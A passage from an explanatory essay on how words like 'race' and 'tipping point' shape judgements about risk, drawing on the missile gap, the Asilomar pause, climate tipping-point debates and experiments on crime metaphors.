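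A false belief of this kind can start a race that neither side wants. In the earlier example of two level firms facing a 30% risk, a firm should step if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that its rival is stepping. A mistaken intelligence report could easily raise its estimate above that level, and the rival might then step too.

Better observation corrected the error, but the United States went on to deploy about 1,000 of its new Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said in 1967 that with better information about Soviet plans, the country would not have needed so large an arsenal. Surplus missiles can sit in silos for decades, but if the country had instead taken an extra step towards an unknown threshold, it might have discovered its mistake too late.

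The missile gap doesn't show that warnings about a rival are usually exaggerated. In September 1949 the CIA still thought mid-1953 was the most likely date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, although the Soviet Union had tested one three weeks earlier. Analysts had little direct evidence in both cases.

### Asilomar

The pause in some recombinant DNA experiments before the 1975 Asilomar conference is the usual example of researchers holding back before anyone knew how dangerous their work was. It lasted about seven months and covered only certain kinds of experiment, so nobody had to give up much. Most of the researchers depended on public grants, and in 1976 the US National Institutes of Health made safety guidelines a condition of its funding. Researchers could also continue more safely by using weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory.

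Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* compares the 1975 Asilomar conference on DNA modification with the 2026 proposals to slow AI. It argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but commercial rivals rarely do, which seems to be the critical difference. Paul Berg, one of the conference's organisers, similarly wrote in *Asilomar 1975: DNA modification secured* (2008) that most of the scientists in the 1970s worked for public institutions and could speak freely, while many of their successors worked for companies. Commercial interests weren't entirely absent, since Stanford University applied for a patent on the technique in 1974, but Genentech, the first company built on it, opened only after the conference.

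Homeland Security Newswire illustrates commercial pressure with Boeing, which hid the limitations of its 737 Max while trying to catch up with Airbus. The comparison supports the claim that a firm may conceal a danger even when an accident would badly damage the firm. But it fails as a guide to what happens next, because regulators grounded the 737 Max after two crashes and Boeing changed the design, whereas nobody could make such a correction after a catastrophe that left no survivors.

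Commercial rivals can also accept limits that bind their competitors, as makers of ozone-destroying gases did under the Montreal Protocol. Asilomar seems a reasonable model for a short pause among researchers who share a funder, but the Montreal Protocol is a closer model for companies competing for customers.

### What the word "race" assumes

Competition over a technology may lack the finish line and single winner that the word "race" implies, because firms can keep improving their products indefinitely and several can make money at once. How the prize is divided can determine whether firms face a prisoners' dilemma. At a 10% risk, the same two firms face one if the leader takes the whole prize of 40. If the leader takes only 60%, pulling ahead gains a firm 4 compared with an equal split but adds an expected loss of 10, so a firm that expects its rival to hold will hold too. The dilemma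 arises only if the leader takes more than three quarters of the prize.

Someone who calls competition in AI a race assumes, often without giving evidence, that the leader takes nearly everything. President Trump stated this assumption openly when he argued that whoever wins AI wins.

Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, argue that describing AI development as a race is dangerous even if no race is taking place. It can make countries feel insecure and discourage them from talking to one another, which may start a real race. A real race would increase the pressure to neglect safety and the risk of conflict, and the winner could end up with too much power. They suggest presenting AI as a shared project for the common good instead.

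Avoiding the word "race" doesn't remove the competition. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021) argues that military spending on AI is too small to count as an arms race, but that countries may still field unsafe systems because they fear falling behind. Companies are rivals too. According to Homeland Security Newswire, Anthropic and OpenAI were each trying in September 2026 to dominate the market before selling shares to the public. A company that believed it had no serious rival would overestimate how much its own pause could achieve. "Competition" is usually the safer word, because it leaves open how much the leader gains and whether the contest ever ends.

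Terms from game theory can mislead in the same way. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* objects to describing climate policy as a prisoners' dilemma, in which cutting emissions is always a sacrifice. When one country supports solar and wind power, manufacturers learn to make the equipment more cheaply, which gives other countries a selfish reason to buy it. A negotiator who thinks of every cut as a sacrifice will put too much effort into preventing free riding and too little into lowering prices.

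### What "tipping point" assumes

The word "point" suggests a single sharp line. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) argue in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that it does so even when the speaker admits not knowing where the line is. Their main example is the Atlantic overturning circulation, a system of currents that carries warm water north. One review put the threshold for its collapse between 1.4 and 8.0 °C of global warming, with low confidence. In at least some climate models, the circulation sometimes collapses and sometimes survives under identical emissions. If the real ocean behaves like that, no level of emissions separates safety from collapse, so more research can't find one.

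People also confuse tipping points with political targets. Kopp and colleagues cite interviews and surveys from 2017 showing that this confusion was common among participants in climate negotiations, and they found many references to "the 1.5 °C tipping point". If warming passes 1.5 °C without a sudden disaster, the public may trust scientists less. Others may decide that all is lost, or call for risky emergency measures such as reflecting sunlight. An agreed limit can be a useful place to stop, but defending it by claiming that disaster begins there puts it at risk.

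Tim Lenton, who helped establish the term "tipping point" in climate science, rejected the criticism. He told Grist that tipping points are real and well established, and that the critics had misrepresented his and his colleagues' efforts to define them. *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems* (Abrams, Pereira and colleagues, 2026), which Lenton co-wrote, restricts the term to changes that reinforce themselves, begin at a threshold and are hard to reverse.

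They measure self-reinforcement by the loop gain g, the further change that one unit of change causes each time round the loop. If g stays below 1, an initial change of one unit grows to a total of

1 / (1 − g)

and stops. Warming of 1 °C in the Arctic, for instance, melts enough sea ice to add another 0.3 to 0.5 °C in the region. If that were the only feedback and its strength stayed the same, the total would reach between 1.4 and 2 °C and go no further. When g is 1 or more, the change keeps itself going. A feedback can therefore make warming considerably worse without any tipping point.

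Abrams and colleagues accept part of the criticism, saying that most systems have a tipping "surface" rather than a single point. The Amazon rainforest's stability, for example, depends on at least temperature, rainfall, the severity of the dry season and deforestation, so the amount of warming it can survive depends on how much forest people have already cleared. This complicates any agreement, because one country could keep to a limit on emissions and another to a limit on clearing, and the forest could still collapse if each limit assumed that the other pressure would stay low.

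The speed of change can also matter. Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *To tip or not to tip*, point out that a system may tip without crossing a threshold, for instance when conditions change too fast for it to adjust. In Diekert's aquifer, several small steps are as dangerous as one large step of the same total size, but in a system that can't keep up with rapid change, small steps with time between them are safer. A limit on the level alone doesn't address the danger of changing too fast.

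A single threshold can also hide differences between the people at risk. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* treats 4 °C of warming as a rough threshold for a serious risk of global collapse, but notes that frequent flooding could make coral islands such as the Maldives uninhabitable above about 2 °C. A treaty that aims only to keep warming below 4 °C would do little for these islands.

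Although the two sides disagree about the term "tipping point", both accept that large, self-sustaining changes can happen and that their thresholds are very uncertain. For anyone using a model with one fixed threshold, the important question is whether the system has such a threshold, and using the term doesn't show whether it does.

### Does the wording change people's judgements?

In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) tested whether a metaphor affects which policies people prefer. In their first experiment, 485 students read about rising crime in a fictional city. Half read a version that described crime as a wild beast preying on the city, and half read one that described it as a virus infecting the city. Both versions gave the same statistics. Students who read about a beast tended to propose catching and jailing criminals, while those who read about a virus tended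 to propose addressing root causes such as poverty.

In the second experiment, 347 people online read reports that differed only in the word "beast" or "virus". According to Stanford University's announcement, 71% of those who read "beast" called for more enforcement, compared with 54% of those who read "virus". Seeing either word before a report without the metaphor had no such effect. In a related test of what people would investigate next, the metaphor made a difference at the start of the report but not at the end. When asked what had influenced them, participants generally pointed to the statistics. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2013) found that the metaphor still had an effect when people chose from a list of policies.

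Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) did not find the effect in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, which reports one experiment in the Netherlands and three in the United States. They added a neutral version, "Crime is a problem", and tested the text with and without other phrases that might support the metaphor, such as "defense systems have weakened". Reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they read. The first three experiments had about a 95% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but less than a 30% chance of detecting a small one. By the researchers' calculation, detecting a small effect required at least 967 people. They made the fourth experiment large enough to do so and again found no effect of the metaphor.

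*Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2015) then reported that opinion about crime had shifted in the meantime but that the metaphors still influenced people. Together, the studies make it unlikely that one word reliably causes a large change in opinion, but a smaller effect that depends on the topic and the rest of the text remains possible.

Research on climate change has also found little effect from talk of tipping points. In an experiment that Kopp and colleagues describe, some members of the public read about gradual climate change, others read about tipping points, and a third group received no information. The first two groups did not differ significantly in how controllable they thought climate change was or how effective they thought action would be. In *An Up-HILL Battle*, Macneill, Martin and colleagues (2026) reviewed earlier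 research and found no evidence that talk of tipping points makes people see climate change as riskier or do more about it.

Misunderstanding seems a more serious problem than persuasion. Macneill and colleagues held discussions with 29 staff of the Met Office, Britain's weather service, who often gave scientific terms their everyday meanings and made their own assumptions about likelihood and timescale. Scientists sometimes leave such terms undefined. The physical science volume of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change's latest complete assessment uses the word "collapse" 79 times without defining it.

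Thibodeau and Boroditsky's online experiments took only five or six minutes, so they also can't measure how a metaphor affects policymaking over years. *AI is Like…* (Maas, 2023) reviews 55 analogies for AI and traces how such comparisons can affect a technology, from its design to court decisions. Officials who think of advanced AI as a weapon may first consult arms-control experts, while those who think of it as a consumer product may first consult safety regulators. They would then hear different advice, even if the comparison itself persuaded nobody.

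It is hard to tell how often the metaphor comes before the policy. Thibodeau and Boroditsky mention the American "war on drugs" of the 1980s, which came with longer prison sentences, and a Chicago programme in which an epidemiologist treats violence like an infectious disease. But politicians who already want long sentences have a reason to speak of war, and an epidemiologist may see contagion because of medical training. Similarly, a government that has already decided to develop AI as fast as possible has a reason to call the competition a race.
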